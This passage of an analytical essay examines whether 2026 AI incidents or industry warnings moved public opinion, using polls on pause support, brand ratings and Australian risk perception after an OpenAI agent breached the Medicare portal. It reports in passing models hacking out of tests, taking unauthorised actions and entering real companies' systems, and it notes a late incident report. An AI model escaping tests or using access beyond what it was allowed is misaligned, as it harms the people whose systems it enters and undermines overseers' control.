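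More polls would help if incidents and warnings came at different times, but in 2026 they mostly came together, partly because each led to the other. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon by pointing out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests, so his warning also reported an incident. Warnings also influenced what companies did. Nolan reports that, partly in response to growing alarm among researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. Anyone who approved of the pause was therefore approving of conduct that warnings had helped bring about.

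Coxon's resignation is the closest example of a warning without a new incident, because OpenAI didn't disclose its six further cases until the following week. A pollster interviewing 500 people a day could have compared the three days before his post with the three days after it. But even with 1,500 people in each period and no weighting, the margin of error on a change from about 40% would be 3.5 points, so the poll would probably have missed a three-point rise in worry.

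Another possible approach is to compare countries, since the news about American AI companies reached many countries whose leaders took different positions on AI. Public First surveyed people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain, and between 45% and 51% in each country wanted a pause. Opinion was about as cautious in the United States, where Trump favoured rapid development, as in Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, supported a more careful approach. This suggests that national leaders had not yet had much influence on overall support for a pause. The comparison can't show whether the incidents or the industry's own warnings mattered more, because people in all six countries could hear about both.

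### Did OpenAI lose ground to its rivals?

The performance view makes a more specific prediction, which national opinion of AI can't test. If people judge companies by their conduct, OpenAI should have lost more support than companies with fewer or less serious incidents. The quantity to measure is

(OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rival after − rival before)

Subtracting the rival's change removes the effect of anything that affected both companies equally, such as general fear of AI or a bad month for technology firms. It also removes the effect of general warnings about extinction, if people apply them equally to both companies.

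No pollster appears to have published comparable ratings of these companies from before and after the September disclosures. In YouGov's July index, among Americans who knew each brand, ChatGPT had an impression score of 22.4, Claude had 15.2, and the average AI brand had 10.4. In August, 33.7% of people who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT, a larger share than for any other tool, although Gemini had gained most during the year, according to Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026). Those gains came before OpenAI's disclosures, so they can't have been a reaction to them.

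The ratings of company heads are only suggestive. In Navigator's October survey, 13% viewed OpenAI's Sam Altman favourably and 22% unfavourably, compared with 6% and 12% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Among people with an opinion, 37% were favourable to Altman and 33% to Amodei, a difference well within the margin of error. Altman was therefore not clearly less popular than Amodei in this group, even after a summer of disclosures about OpenAI. In May, Altman's net rating had been 18 points worse than Amodei's in the survey published by Veleonis, but the two surveys differ too much in how many people gave no opinion to show that Altman had caught up.

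Most Americans also know too little about AI executives to readily punish one and spare another. Navigator found that 65% weren't familiar with Altman and 83% weren't familiar with Amodei. With ratings like these and 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on a change in Altman's net favourability relative to Amodei's is about seven points, so a single pair of polls could easily miss a moderate penalty for OpenAI. Morning Consult is more likely to detect one because it conducts 700 to 5,000 surveys a month about each brand in each country. Its figures for August to November would be the most useful evidence on this question.

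Even then, the comparison would need care, because OpenAI's rivals had incidents of their own. Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions outside the company. If OpenAI lost no ground to these companies, people might have ignored its conduct or decided that all three were equally careless.

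Anthropic would make the most informative comparison, because elite criticism of it was new. Nolan notes that earlier researchers who resigned in protest had mostly criticised OpenAI, while Coxon's resignation turned attention to Anthropic. If people follow elite cues, Anthropic's reputation was at greater risk in September than in earlier rounds of criticism, whereas if they judge companies by their conduct, the Medicare breach and the late notification should have hurt OpenAI's reputation more.

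### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australians had the best reason to react to an incident, because the breach hit a public service they know well in their own country, and their government blamed a company by name. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it, and raised it at the United Nations the next day. On 10 November he announced a regulator with the power to fine AI companies, compulsory incident reports and independent testing of models. The opposition supported the plan, and criticism came mainly from people who wanted tougher measures, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026).

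Both main views therefore predict that Australians would become more worried, whether they were judging safety performance after the incident or following the main parties, which supported stricter rules.

Yet opinion seems to have hardly changed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks whether AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% said yes in 2024 and 64% in March 2026. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) puts the figure at 65% by November. The March survey had 2,013 respondents, according to Property Update. If the November survey was about as large, the one-point rise has a margin of error of about three points. The breach might therefore have raised the figure by as much as four points, but a large shift is unlikely.

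This conclusion depends on when Lowy conducted the interviews. Xinhua published the result nearly eight weeks after Albanese announced the breach, but did not give the interview dates. If some interviews took place before 23 September, the result would be weaker evidence of how people reacted.

The much larger 12-point rise between 2024 and March 2026 happened before the agent entered the portal, so neither the breach nor Albanese's criticism can explain it. Concern about jobs is one possible explanation, since 76% of Australians told Pew in 2026 that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Older fears may also have grown. In October 2025, 25% of Australians told Roy Morgan (2025) that AI posed a risk of human extinction within two decades, up from 20% in 2023.

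Australians may also have thought the breach was minor. They had already seen much larger data thefts, including one in 2022 that affected 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank and one in 2024 that exposed the information of 12.9 million people. The Medicare portal held only aggregate statistics, and Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal data. Japanese opinion of nuclear power changed much more after Fukushima, but that accident drove families from their homes. By Slovic's account, the Medicare breach should still have alarmed people as a sign of what agents might do next. The Lowy figures suggest that few people changed their overall view of AI because of it.

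They might still have changed their view of OpenAI, since Lowy asked only about AI in general. Polls that asked Australians the same questions about their trust in OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before and after 23 September would test the performance view much more directly. The inquiry into the breach also made it possible to study elite cues. Qubit reports that on 29 September, six days after condemning OpenAI, Albanese said it was working constructively and openly with his government. If Australians' trust in OpenAI fell after the first statement and recovered after the second, while views in New Zealand or Canada didn't change, his words would be a more likely cause than the breach. But OpenAI apologised on the day of the second statement, so the apology could also explain a recovery.
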